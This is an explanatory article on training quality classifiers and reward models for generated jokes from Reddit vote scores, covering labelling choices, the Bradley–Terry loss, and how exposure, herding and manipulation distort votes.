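# Using crowd votes to train quality classifiers for generated text: jokes, filtering and subjective labels

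## What is a quality classifier trained on crowd votes?

A quality classifier is a machine-learning model that estimates how good a piece of text is. Some are trained on readers' votes, such as those on Reddit, a discussion site divided into topic forums where members vote posts up or down. Its joke forum, r/Jokes, had over 16 million members according to *Humor Detection* (Weller and Seppi, 2019). Every joke there has a vote score, which is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one that Reddit adds. A collection of texts stored with their vote scores is called a vote-scored corpus. A model trained on such a corpus can estimate how readers would vote on a joke nobody has posted yet, including one written by a language model.

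### Why generated jokes need sorting

A language model can write hundreds of jokes in a minute, but most of them are weak. They also used to be repetitive. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Tikhonov and Ivanov, 2026) cites a 2023 test of ChatGPT in which over 90% of 1,008 jokes were repeats of the same 25. Tikhonov and Ivanov got more variety by combining several models and asking for lists of associations before asking for jokes. This gave them 50 candidates for each prompt, from which they had to pick one. SemEval-2026 is a language processing competition, and in its humour task people voted between pairs of jokes. Tikhonov and Ivanov's entry came first in English and Chinese. They argue that selection, more than generation, is now often the bottleneck. Winning doesn't prove this on its own, because their entry also used three strong generators.

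A program can filter generated computer code by running tests and keeping what passes. Jokes have no such tests. A program can count words, look for a required keyword or remove near-copies, but none of these checks measures whether a joke is funny. Larson (2026), in *Comedic Fool's Gold*, tried an automatic measure of surprise, which rewarded a reply for departing from the expected continuation while still fitting a predicted twist. It passed 12 of 50 witty replies and 13 of 50 replies whose words Larson had shuffled into nonsense. Adding a fluency check caught the shuffled replies, but the combined measure also rejected some of the witty ones. Humour may be especially hard to check with programs. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, compared seven fields and found that programs could check the smallest share of describable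 preferences in humour.

The remaining option is to use human judgments. Paying raters works but is slow and expensive, while voters on public sites have already provided rough ratings for free. *The rJokes Dataset* (Weller and Seppi, 2020) contains more than 550,000 Reddit jokes with their vote scores.

### From votes to a filter in four steps

Suppose someone wants a one-line joke about a lighthouse keeper. (The jokes and numbers in this example are invented.)

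First, a script downloads jokes from r/Jokes and stores each one with its vote score. Few of them, perhaps none, will mention lighthouses, but that may not matter much because the model has to learn what well-liked jokes have in common across topics.

Next, researchers turn the votes into labels, which are the answers the model should learn to give for each text. Raw vote scores make awkward labels because they run from zero into the tens of thousands and a few texts score far higher than the rest, so researchers usually simplify them. Suppose a joke about a ferry captain has a vote score of 3,100 and a joke about a plumber has a score of 4. Researchers could label the captain joke "good" and the plumber joke "bad", or they could pair the two jokes and record that the captain joke did better.

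The third step is training. The model receives the text without the votes and produces a number. A training program compares that number with the label, adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce the error, and repeats this over many thousands of jokes. Some jokes are held back so that researchers can test the model on texts it wasn't trained on. The finished model is a scorer, which here means any model trained to give a text a number for quality. Strictly, a classifier outputs a class such as good or bad, but most classifiers first compute a probability, which can serve as a score.

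Finally, the scorer meets new text. A language model writes 50 lighthouse jokes and the scorer gives each one a number. A filter, meaning a rule that keeps or discards generated texts according to a scorer, decides what anyone gets to see. Four of the 50 might come out like this:

| Candidate | Score | Filter: keep everything above 0 | Filter: keep only the highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| My uncle kept a lighthouse for thirty years. Nobody ever tried to take it off him. | 1.9 | keep | keep |
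| The lighthouse keeper quit. Too many ups and downs. | 0.4 | keep | discard |
| Why did the lighthouse keeper marry a candle? She was the light of his life. | −0.8 | discard | discard |
| A lighthouse keeper looks after the lamp of a lighthouse. | −2.3 | discard | discard |

Someone has to choose the score threshold. A higher one lets fewer weak jokes through but also rejects more good ones. Best-of-*n* selection keeps only the highest-scoring of *n* candidates, so it needs no threshold, but it returns a joke even when every candidate is bad.

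A scorer becomes a reward model when its output is used to train or steer the generator. *Lecture 2* of Lambert's course on training language models with human feedback describes a reward model as compressing complex, subjective human judgements into a single number. The reward model scores the generator's text, and the training procedure changes the generator so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. The same network can be used for filtering and for training, and much of the literature calls it a "reward model" in both cases. A filter that overrates a weak joke lets that one joke through, but a reward model that makes the same mistake can lead the generator to keep producing similar jokes. Rejection sampling combines the two uses, in that developers filter a batch of outputs and then train the generator on those that pass.

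### Ratings, comparisons and how to read the results

The ferry captain and the plumber illustrate two kinds of label. A pointwise label rates a single text, for example as "good" or with a score of 3,100, while a pairwise label records only which of two texts people preferred. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert calls these ratings and rankings, and reports that almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings and keeps ratings as supplementary data. Pairwise labels are attractive because raters can choose the funnier of two texts without having to agree on what a three out of five means.

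Votes do not fit this division neatly. A Reddit reader who upvotes a joke is not comparing it with anything in particular, so the votes arrive pointwise, and researchers make the pairs afterwards by setting two vote scores side by side. Such a pair is arguably weaker evidence than a real comparison in which one person saw both jokes. Tikhonov and Ivanov worked with both. They had pairs derived from Reddit votes, and they had 2,543 direct comparisons from Humor Arena, a site of their own where visitors could also answer that both jokes were good or both bad. (They dropped those answers before training.)

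Pairwise accuracy measures how often a scorer gives the higher number to the joke that people preferred. Guessing gives 50%, so a scorer at 60% has learned only a little. Tikhonov and Ivanov reached 83% on their Reddit pairs, while a language model that they simply asked which joke was better reached 41%, which is below chance. Accuracy also depends on how hard the pairs are. A joke with 20,000 votes against a joke with none makes an easy pair, but 300 votes against 250 is close to a toss-up, probably for readers as well. When readers split evenly over a pair, no scorer can reliably predict the next reader's choice. Two accuracy figures can therefore be compared only if their pairs were about equally hard.

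Correlation measures agreement across a whole list of texts. Pearson's correlation, the common version, runs from −1 to 1. At 1 the predicted scores rise in a straight line with the real ones, and at 0 the two have no linear relation. *Engagement Undermines Safety* (2025), which examines stereotypes and toxicity in generated humour, includes a scorer trained on r/Jokes to predict the logarithm of a joke's upvotes. According to the paper, a high Pearson value indicates that the model also ranks jokes correctly by funniness. That is a fair rule of thumb, but Pearson's measure depends on distances as well as order, so a few extreme jokes can raise it even when the middle of the list is poorly ranked. Spearman's correlation uses only the ranks, so it is a better test of ranking. Neither is very informative about the top of the list, which is nearly all that matters for a filter that keeps one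 joke out of 50.

### Detecting a joke and judging a joke

Almost any classifier would detect that the sentence about looking after the lamp is not a joke. Choosing among the other three lighthouse candidates is a different task, but researchers have tended to call both tasks humour detection. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) defines humour detection as determining whether a text is meant to be humorous, but counts rating the degree of humour as a variant of it. Weller and Seppi titled a paper *Humor Detection* even though its main novelty was to assess whether a joke is any good.

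Weller and Seppi's model was right 98.6% of the time on a mixture of short jokes and sentences from news articles. On Reddit jokes alone, where it had to separate those with about 200 or more upvotes from the rest, it was right 72.4% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Weller and Seppi remark that spotting a non-joke seems the easier task. They matched the sentences for length, but news prose still reads very differently from a joke, so a model can do very well on style alone without judging how funny a joke is.

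Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *SemEval-2021 Task 7*, made detection harder on purpose. They avoided news and took their non-jokes from Twitter accounts that post trivia, celebrity remarks and film quotations, partly because questions with answers and snatches of dialogue look like jokes. The best system still reached an F1 score of 0.985 out of 1. (F1 combines how many of the jokes a system finds with how many of its finds really are jokes.)

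We learn more from the human ratings in that competition than from the systems. Twenty people rated each of the 10,000 texts, and Meaney and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.736 for whether the writer meant a text as a joke, but 0.124 for how funny it was. The drop is very large, though some of it must come from the five-point scale used for funniness, which leaves more room to differ than a yes or no.

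People may agree more when they compare jokes than when they rate them. Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorRank*, gave three people 90 pairs of generated jokes, picked so that both jokes in a pair were funny, and asked which was better. Agreement (alpha) was 0.416, usually considered moderate. The texts and the question differ from those of Meaney and colleagues, so the two figures do not show that comparisons produce more agreement than ratings. They suggest that people share some judgement about quality, though much less than they share about what counts as a joke. A scorer can learn only that shared judgement from a crowd. When a model is reported to be 98% accurate at humour, it matters whether it was identifying jokes or judging their quality.

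### LMAONet and the objection from taste

*LMAONet*, a 2019 course project by two Stanford students, Simone and Cruz, is an early and blunt statement of the idea. They criticized researchers for evaluating joke generators with paid ratings or their own opinion, and proposed that Reddit votes are "a sufficient proxy" for how funny a joke is. They collected 113,724 jokes of up to 200 characters from five joke forums. They scored each joke by its ratio of upvotes to downvotes, weighted by how its number of votes compared with the average, so that a popular joke beat an obscure one with the same ratio. They then split the ranked jokes into five equal tiers, from 0 to 4, and trained a small neural network to predict a joke's tier from its words, mainly by detecting telling three-word phrases. The network could score about 10,000 jokes in a second, far faster than human raters.

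Simone and Cruz report that the network named the right tier for 89% of unseen jokes. That figure deserves suspicion because the same network reached only 74% with three tiers, which should be easier than five since a random guess is right one time in three instead of one in five. The students attribute the difference to the extra information in the finer scale, which hardly explains it. In the same year, Weller and Seppi got 72.4% with only two classes, using a far larger model already trained on billions of words.

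The students also asked 68 people to rate ten jokes from 0 to 4, and they print three of the cases. In two, the network's prediction was within one tier of the human rating. The third was a pun on "patients" and "patience", which the network rated 4 but both the Reddit votes and the human raters put at 1. Simone and Cruz also added the scorer's output to the training of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to try to make its jokes funnier, but the training never converged. They think the most likely cause is that the generator starts out producing incoherent text, which the scorer rates at zero, so the generator is penalized for being unfunny as well as for being incoherent.

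Simone and Cruz called their score objective, but a more basic objection is that when two people disagree about whether a joke is funny, neither is wrong. There is then no fact about funniness for a classifier to get right, and one might conclude that the labels don't measure anything.

The objection is a good reason to avoid the word "objective". It is a weaker objection to the scorer, which only has to predict how a particular crowd voted. Lambert notes that developers generally use preferences when there is no right answer, and Tikhonov and Ivanov suggest treating a humour label as one sample from a spread of preferences. But lasting differences in taste mean that a score reflects the taste of the crowd that produced it. Weller and Seppi asked 199 online workers whether they found jokes from the Reddit collection funny. The workers' majority verdict matched the Reddit label in 66.3% of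 cases, compared with 72.4% for the model. Part of that gap may come from the question, since the workers answered yes or no without knowing how many votes a joke needed to be labelled funny. Weller and Seppi think the model had learned the specific kind of humour that r/Jokes readers enjoy.

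## What does a vote count measure besides quality?

A joke's vote score is roughly the number of people who see it multiplied by its net approval rate, which is the share of viewers who upvote it minus the share who downvote it. If 5% of viewers upvote a joke and nobody downvotes it, it gains 10 votes from 200 viewers and 1,000 from 20,000. The joke itself mainly affects the approval rate, which also depends on who votes and on the votes already showing.

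*Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (Stoddard, 2015) defines a post's quality as the score it would receive if the site showed every post to the same number of randomly chosen users and hid the votes so far. This definition excludes the effects of unequal exposure and visible earlier votes. Quality in this sense is still one crowd's taste, but real vote scores can differ greatly from it.

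### How many people saw the post

Reddit shows posts with more votes to more people, who then add more votes. In 2014, according to Stoddard, it sorted the posts within a forum by this formula:

log₁₀(upvotes − downvotes) − (age in minutes ÷ 750)

Because of the logarithm, going from 10 votes to 100 raises a post only as much as going from 1 to 10. The time term lowers the post by the same amount every 12.5 hours, so a post with 100 net votes ranks equally with one that has 10 and is 12.5 hours newer. A joke that readers miss in its first hours is therefore unlikely to be noticed later.

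Stoddard found a natural experiment on Hacker News, a similar site for programming news. He selected articles that entered the main ranking with exactly 3 upvotes and within 30 minutes of submission. Which page such an article landed on depended mostly on what else was in the ranking at that moment. Few users look past the first page, and articles that started there ended with a median of 35 votes, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third.

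Timing affects votes on comments too. In *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that early replies in a Reddit thread attract more replies and upvotes than later ones, so some datasets pair only comments with suitable posting times. They also point out that a dull comment in a busy forum may get more votes than an interesting one in a quiet forum. The same problem arises within one forum as it grows. In *Is reddit experiencing "upvote inflation"?*, Olson (2014) says that each upvote counts for less when more are in circulation. A score of 500 could be exceptional one year and ordinary a few years later.

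Many posts get almost no attention. *Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored* (Olson, 2015) examined every Reddit post from August 2014 and found that about 52% finished without a single net upvote. Some of them were surely bad, but Gilbert's 2013 study of Reddit's picture forum, r/pics, suggests that many were not. Of the links that eventually became most popular there, 52% had gone unnoticed the first time someone posted them. (The match with Olson's figure is a coincidence, since his is a share of all posts.) Gilbert considered whether the later posters had written better titles. Most reposts had a different title but kept most of the original words, so he wrote that if titles explain the result, "the mechanism is probably subtle" (quoted in Nieman Lab).

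Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones. Unless votes were faked, thousands of people must have liked a joke with 10,000 votes, but a joke with a score of 1 may have bored everyone who read it or had no readers.

### When voters can see the score

A post with many votes may keep gaining them because it is good or because people follow the crowd, and ordinary voting data can't easily separate the two. One way to separate them is to run the same contest several times. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, using a website where 14,341 people, mostly young Americans, could play, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. In each of two experiments with about 7,000 people, the site randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands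 and songs. It split the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people, where they also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. The download counts in every world started at zero.

In every one of the eight worlds, in both experiments, the popular songs were more dominant than in the independent group. Success was also less predictable. A song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. That comparison is important because the worlds were small. In the second experiment a song averaged only about 21 downloads per world, so some difference would have arisen by luck alone. Both effects were stronger in this second experiment, where the site sorted songs by popularity instead of placing them at random. (It also drew a different audience, 74% female against 36% in the first, though Salganik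 and colleagues doubt that this mattered much.)

They measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group. Better songs did better on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up by Salganik and Watts with 12,207 participants, reversed the popularity ranking, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time.

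The download counts may have influenced people's attention rather than their taste. Stoddard cites a reanalysis by Krumme and colleagues, which found that the counts affected which songs people played but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it.

For five months, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, gave some new comments on a news site a random first vote, up or down, and left the rest alone. Most of the 101,281 comments in the experiment were untouched controls, although MIT News describes them as manipulated. According to a news report on the website of Observatório da Imprensa, 4,049 comments were upvoted and 1,942 downvoted. The first person to see a comment with a fake upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first person to see a control comment.

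*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) reports a similar test on Reddit. Every two minutes from September 2013 to January 2014, a program gave the newest post an upvote, a downvote or nothing, sometimes after a delay of up to an hour, and recorded the post's score four days later. The test covered 93,019 posts in three groups of nearly equal size. A second program did the same with 96,486 comments. (The paper's introduction gives 128,316, apparently because it counts the downvoted comments twice.) The table shows how a single random vote changed the average final score in both studies.

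| Where | After one random upvote | After one random downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on a news site (Muchnik and colleagues) | +25% | no clear change |
| Posts on Reddit (Glenski and Weninger) | +11% | −5% |
| Comments on Reddit (Glenski and Weninger) | no clear change | −37% |

The results for downvotes conflict, probably because the sites work differently. The news site listed comments by date, so a fake vote could influence readers' opinions without moving the comment. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some readers followed a fake downvote, others corrected it, and the two reactions cancelled out. On Reddit, a vote also changes a post's position. Glenski and Weninger attribute the gain for posts largely to added visibility, and suspect that a single downvote pushed some comments out of the 200 Reddit displays by default.

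The 11% is an average over a very lopsided distribution. At least half of all posts ended with a score of 2 or less, and the extra vote made the most difference among the few that scored highly. It raised a post's chance of reaching a score of 2,000 by about 25%.

Jokes may be less prone to herding than political comments. MIT News reports that Muchnik and colleagues found positive herding under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under "fun", economics, IT or general news. This evidence is encouraging but not strong, because 4,049 upvoted comments spread over seven topics average fewer than 600 per topic, which may be too few to reveal a modest effect. *Culling the herd*, a 2016 experiment with likes on a video-on-demand service, also tentatively suggests that ratings are less prone to herding when people have other information about quality. Someone who has just read a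 joke has plenty of information about it, but so did the people reading comments on the news site. Even without herding, a joke's vote count depends on how many people see it.

### Voters, moderators and reposts

Voters are a minority of readers. Glenski and Weninger cite a rule of thumb that 90% of users only look, 9% vote or edit and 1% post new material. These figures are more folklore than measurement, but voters clearly select themselves by choosing to join the forum, open the post and press a button. Ethayarajh and colleagues at Stanford, who built a large dataset of preferences from Reddit comments, note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from Western, English-speaking countries. They also warn that Reddit scores may not match what people would choose if they voted independently.

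Vote counts capture dislike less fully than liking. Most votes on Reddit are upvotes, and the site discourages downvoting anything that isn't spam, off-topic or otherwise improper. Moderators can also hide the downvote button in their own forum, as *Down with Downvotes* (Yarosh, 2017) describes. A reader who is tired of puns can scroll past one without downvoting it. A joke that a tenth of readers love and half find tiresome could therefore outscore one that most readers mildly enjoy.

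A post's score also depends on how long moderators leave it up. On Reddit, votes can bury a post, but only moderators and their bots can remove it, according to *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025). If a moderator takes down a crude joke after two hours, its score mostly reflects those two hours. Reddit has also deliberately blurred its vote totals to hinder spammers, and Glenski and Weninger report that since July 2014 it has shown only a "semi-accurate" points figure.

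Reposting gives the same text several different scores. Stoddard studied 61,110 YouTube videos posted to r/videos in 2012. Among those that became popular on Reddit and had over a million views on YouTube, only 59% succeeded on the first post. Reposts give good material another chance, but they can also count against it. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018), a review of research on the site, describes a model of resubmitted pictures that includes penalties for earlier success and for posting to the same community twice. Familiarity probably hurts jokes more than pictures, since a punchline works best on people who haven't heard it. An old joke may therefore score low only because readers already know it.

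Votes also partly reflect how topical a joke is. A joke about this week's election may do very well now and baffle readers in a year, and a scorer that receives only the text cannot detect that some of the votes were due to the news. The size of the effect seems to vary by site. When Stoddard added a term for age to his statistical model, the share of variance the model explained rose from 51% to 63% on Hacker News, but barely rose or even fell on the Reddit forums he studied.

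### Manipulated votes and machine-written posts

A dataset collected today faces two further problems, organised voting and machine-generated text. Most recent studies of vote manipulation look at sites where the stakes are higher than on a joke forum. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) examines a site where visitors compare answers from language models. In simulations based on 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred rigged votes were enough to improve a model's rank.

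Fact-checking systems are vulnerable too, although some require agreement between people who usually disagree. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) studied the core method X and Meta use to rate user-written notes, and calculated that coordinated voters could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings each. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) finds that if about 20% of raters coordinate, they can suppress every helpful note with a particular slant. These results show what attackers could do, not how often they do it. Reddit's vote score doesn't require similar agreement across groups, but someone gaming r/Jokes would also gain much less.

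In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) looked for machine-written text in 51 Reddit forums from 2022 to 2024. They found little overall, with peaks of up to 9% in some forums in some months and 3.13% of comments in r/funny in May 2023. These estimates are deliberately low, because they counted only text that their detector flagged with at least 99% probability. They also excluded anything under 250 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), so their figures don't cover one-line jokes. The machine-written text got about as many votes as human text and occasionally more.

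*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) tested 223,775 comments from 149 forums and found that machine-written comments had not grown faster in question-and-answer forums than in others. This is reassuring about relative growth, but it doesn't show how many comments are machine-written in total.

A machine-written joke that people upvote is still useful training data, because the votes come from people. Automated votes are more worrying and much harder to study. In *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026) traced 3,389 bots through their posts and comments, which don't reveal how an account votes. They believe they undercounted the covert bots. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, is an extreme case of automated voting. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), 97.3% of comments there have no upvotes, and a post's votes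 are far more closely related to how much discussion it attracts than to its length or whether it contains a link.

### How closely scores follow quality

With so many distortions, one might expect vote scores to be nearly useless. Stoddard expected a weak relationship and found a fairly strong one. Every ten minutes for about two weeks in 2014, he recorded the votes and position of each article on Hacker News and in five Reddit forums. He then fitted this model:

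expected votes in ten minutes = exp(position + quality + *a* × age + *b* × log(current score))

Here exp is the exponential function, and *a* and *b* measure how strongly age and the visible score affect voting. The position term belongs to the slot, and the quality term stays with a post as it moves. Because posts change position over time, the model can estimate the two terms separately. Stoddard tested the method by applying it to the eight worlds of the music experiment and predicting downloads in the independent group. The predictions explained 80% of the variation in downloads between songs.

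The Spearman correlation between estimated quality and final score ranged from 0.54 in r/worldnews to 0.80 on Hacker News, and was 0.63 in r/videos and r/pics. Posts of similar quality could still get very different scores, but few mediocre posts became top hits and few excellent ones finished near the bottom.

These figures may overstate how well votes measure quality. The quality estimates come from the same votes as the scores, which may explain some of the agreement between them. Stoddard also left out posts with too few votes to analyse. Of about 5,000 articles submitted to Hacker News in the period, only 1,500 reached the main ranking, and only a quarter of the pictures on r/pics entered its top 100. None of the forums was devoted to jokes.

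Stoddard suggests that many posts disappear early whatever their quality, but that among those that get a reasonable amount of attention, the better ones tend to become more popular. This fits both Gilbert's ignored links and the music experiment. A large gap between the scores of two widely seen jokes is therefore decent evidence about which one the crowd preferred, but a small gap, or a low score on its own, is weak evidence.

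### Two beekeeper jokes

In this invented example, two people post jokes to the same forum on the same day. The first appears at 8 a.m.: "What do you call a beekeeper with no bees? Unemployed." There is so little competition at that hour that six quick upvotes move the joke to the first page, where most of the day's visitors see it. The second appears at 4 p.m.: "My grandfather kept bees for forty years. They sent a representative to the funeral." By then, posts with hundreds of votes fill the first page, and only a few people scroll far enough to see the joke.

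Of every 100 people who see the first joke, 4 upvote it and 2 downvote it. For the second, 9 upvote and 1 downvotes.

| | Unemployed beekeeper, 8 a.m. | Bees at the funeral, 4 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers | 20,000 | 300 |
| Net approval rate | 2% | 8% |
| Vote score, including Reddit's extra point | 401 | 25 |
| Score if 10,000 people had seen each joke | 201 | 801 |

If researchers set the cutoff for a good joke at 200 votes, they will label the first joke "good" and the second "bad" in their training data.

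## How are votes turned into a trained scorer?

Before training a scorer, researchers have to decide whether it should predict a joke's vote score, whether that score passes a cutoff, or which of two jokes has the higher score. Each choice produces different training data and different mistakes. The best-documented methods date from 2019 to 2023 and use language models that are small by current standards, but the labels are still in use.

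### Predicting the logarithm of the score

The most direct recipe is regression, in which the model predicts a number. Weller and Seppi set up this task in 2020 with their rJokes dataset. They downloaded about 1.1 million posts made to r/Jokes between January 2008 and December 2019. They removed posts that users or moderators had deleted, along with posts containing pictures or videos, which left 573,335 jokes. They kept odd spelling and line breaks, because these can be part of a joke. The scores are extremely uneven:

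| Share of jokes with this score or less | Vote score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0 |
| 25% | 1 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 75% | 20 |
| 90% | 103 |
| 100% | 136,353 |

A model trained on these raw numbers would learn mostly from a few hits, because regression usually minimises the squared error. Suppose the model predicts 100,000 votes for a joke that got 110,000, and 5 votes for a joke that got 103. The errors are 10,000 and 98. Squaring them makes the first count about 10,000 times as much as the second, even though the first prediction is excellent and the second rates a joke from the top tenth as average.

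Taking logarithms fixes this, because equal ratios become equal distances. In natural logs, the first error is about 0.1 and the second about 3.0, so after squaring, the second counts about a thousand times as much. Weller and Seppi justify the step on the grounds that a joke with 110,000 upvotes is hardly funnier than one with 100,000.

Zero has no logarithm, so they left scores of zero unchanged. Because the logarithm of 1 is also zero, a joke that nobody voted on, which has a score of 1, gets the same label as a joke that readers voted down to 0. This makes the labels less distinct in the bottom quarter of the data, but votes carry little information there anyway.

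Logarithms do not correct for the forum's growth. The dataset has 84 jokes from 2008 and 122,309 from 2019. The most popular joke from 2008 has 26 votes, while the most popular from 2019 has more than 100,000. A model trained on all years would learn to rate 2008's most popular joke as mediocre. Weller and Seppi dropped everything posted before 2016, when the number of posts had roughly levelled off, and kept 432,457 jokes. They call this an imperfect solution. Ranking each joke against others from the same month would also handle growth, and it would keep the older jokes.

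They then took three language models already trained on large amounts of text and added a final layer to each that outputs a single number. RoBERTa, a model from Facebook, did best. Its predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.474 and a Spearman correlation of 0.435 with the real log scores. BERT, an earlier model from Google, was almost as good, and XLNet was slightly worse.

The predictions can account for about 22% of the variance (the square of the Pearson correlation). The root-mean-square error was 1.614 in log units, or a factor of five, so if the model predicts 20 votes, a real score of 4 or 100 would be a typical miss. Predicting the same average score for every joke would have missed by a factor of about six, so the text of a joke helps only a little.

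Some of the other 78% comes from differences in exposure, which no model given only the text can predict. If those differences matter as much on r/Jokes as on the sites Stoddard studied, even a perfect judge of quality would fall well short of a correlation of 1, and 0.435 is better than it looks. *Engagement Undermines Safety* still used log votes as its label in 2025.

### A cutoff between good and bad

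In 2019, a year before rJokes, Weller and Seppi used a simpler label. Every hour through March and April, their program collected the newest posts on r/Jokes and updated the scores of earlier ones. They saw a natural break in the scores at about 200 votes and used it as their cutoff, which gave them 2,025 funny jokes and 13,884 unfunny ones. They also report that only 6% of jokes scored between 200 and 20,000, which is hard to reconcile with those counts. Jokes posted in the last days of April had little time to reach 200 votes, so a few may have been labeled unfunny only because they were new.

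Only about one joke in eight counted as funny under this rule, so a useless classifier that called every joke unfunny would have been right 87% of the time. To prevent this, Weller and Seppi repeated the funny jokes in the training data until they made up half of it. They also trimmed the test data to an even split of funny and unfunny jokes.

Their comparison between the model, which was based on BERT, and online workers comes from this test. They also tried showing only part of each joke:

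| | Setup only | Punchline only | Whole joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 66.1% | 69.2% | 72.4% |
| Online workers | 49.3% | 59.2% | 66.3% |

From the setup alone, the workers could not tell a popular joke from an unpopular one, as one would expect if the humor depends on the punchline. BERT still scored 66.1%, probably by using features that correlate with popularity on r/Jokes, such as topic, length or a familiar style of opening, but have little to do with whether the joke works. Those features help predict votes but are less useful for choosing among 50 generated jokes that all have the same topic and a similar form.

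The results table lists the workers' 66.3% as accuracy, but the paper's text describes it as the share of jokes they found humorous. If the text is right, the figure can't be compared with the model's 72.4%.

An even split in the test data also makes a filter look better than it would be in use. Suppose the classifier is equally accurate on funny and unfunny jokes, and someone runs it on new r/Jokes posts, of which 13% pass 200 votes. Only about 28% of the jokes it labels funny would pass 200 votes, roughly twice the rate from choosing at random.

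Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) used a lower cutoff in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*. They trained text generators on 4 million Reddit comments, giving a comment 10 points if its votes were positive and none if they were negative. They also trained a classifier to predict which comments would end up positive, and a generator trained on the classifier's predictions earned the full 10 points from it. Because a comment with 2 votes earns as much as one with 2,000, a generator can get the full reward just by avoiding whatever readers vote down.

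### The Bradley–Terry model

Using logs or cutoffs puts all vote scores on one scale, as if every joke had the same chance of being seen. Researchers can avoid that assumption by pairing texts that had similar chances and recording only which got more votes. But a filter needs a number for each text, and these comparisons don't provide one. In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the usual method for turning such comparisons into numbers.

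Their model assumes that each text has a single score, *r*, and that the probability of text A beating text B is

P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) ÷ (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Dividing the top and bottom by e^(r_A) gives

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The right-hand side is the sigmoid function, written σ(r_A − r_B), which turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's.

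During training, the same network scores both texts separately. The formula then gives the probability of the result that the voters actually produced. A good scorer should make all the recorded results as probable as possible together. If the pairs are independent, their joint probability is the product of the individual probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns it into something to minimise. For each pair, the loss is therefore

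loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_other)

Suppose a scorer gives one joke 1.2 and another 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model's probability that the first joke wins is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.8), or 0.69. If the first joke got more votes, the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the second joke got more votes, the model gave the winner a probability of only 0.31, and the loss is 1.17.

The training program then moves the two scores apart or together. The strength of the push on their difference is one minus the probability that the model gave to the recorded winner. In this example, it is 0.31 when the label agrees with the scorer and 0.69, in the opposite direction, when the label is reversed, so a wrong label pushes more than twice as hard as a right one. The imbalance grows as the scorer becomes more confident. With a difference of 4, the strength is 0.02 for a right label and 0.98 for a wrong one. This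 is one reason researchers who use vote data are so careful about which pairs they keep.

Papers write this loss in different ways. Gao and colleagues, whose reply scorer comes next, use

loss = −log [e^(h⁺) ÷ (e^(h⁺) + e^(h⁻))]

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the scores of the reply with more feedback and the one with less. The part in brackets is Bradley and Terry's probability before the division, so the loss is the same. With scores of 1.2 and 0.4 it comes to −log(3.32 ÷ 4.81), which is 0.37 again. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), an early paper from Anthropic, has log(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good)). This is also the same, because −log(1 ÷ (1 + *x*)) equals log(1 + *x*). The formula remains standard: *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) trains its reward models with it.

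*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this kind of training as logistic regression on score differences, and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure. Adding 100 to every score would change none of the probabilities, so zero has no special meaning. A rule such as "keep everything above 0" makes sense only after checking what kind of joke scores 0. Regression on log vote counts doesn't have this problem, because a prediction of 3 means about 20 votes.

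When the labels come from vote scores, a probability of 0.69 means the first joke has a 69% chance of having the higher score, not that 69% of readers prefer it. If 10,000 people compared two jokes and each had a 55% chance of choosing the first, the first would almost always get more votes. A well-trained scorer should then give a probability close to 1, even though nearly half the readers would choose the second.

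### Pairs of replies from the same hour

In 2020, Gao and colleagues at Microsoft trained a family of scorers called DialogRPT on Reddit comments to rank the replies a chatbot might give. To limit the effects of timing and traffic, they paired two comments only if both replied to the same post or comment and appeared within an hour of each other. The winner also had to lead by a minimum margin, both in votes and in its rank among the replies. A comment with more downvotes than upvotes could be the loser of a pair but never the winner.

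Even with these rules, Reddit comments from 2011 and 2012 yielded 133 million pairs, of which 40.7 million compare votes. The rest compare how many direct replies each comment received, compare how long the conversation continued after it, or pair a real reply with a fake one. Gao and colleagues trained a separate model for each kind of pair, starting from a chatbot already trained on 147 million Reddit conversations.

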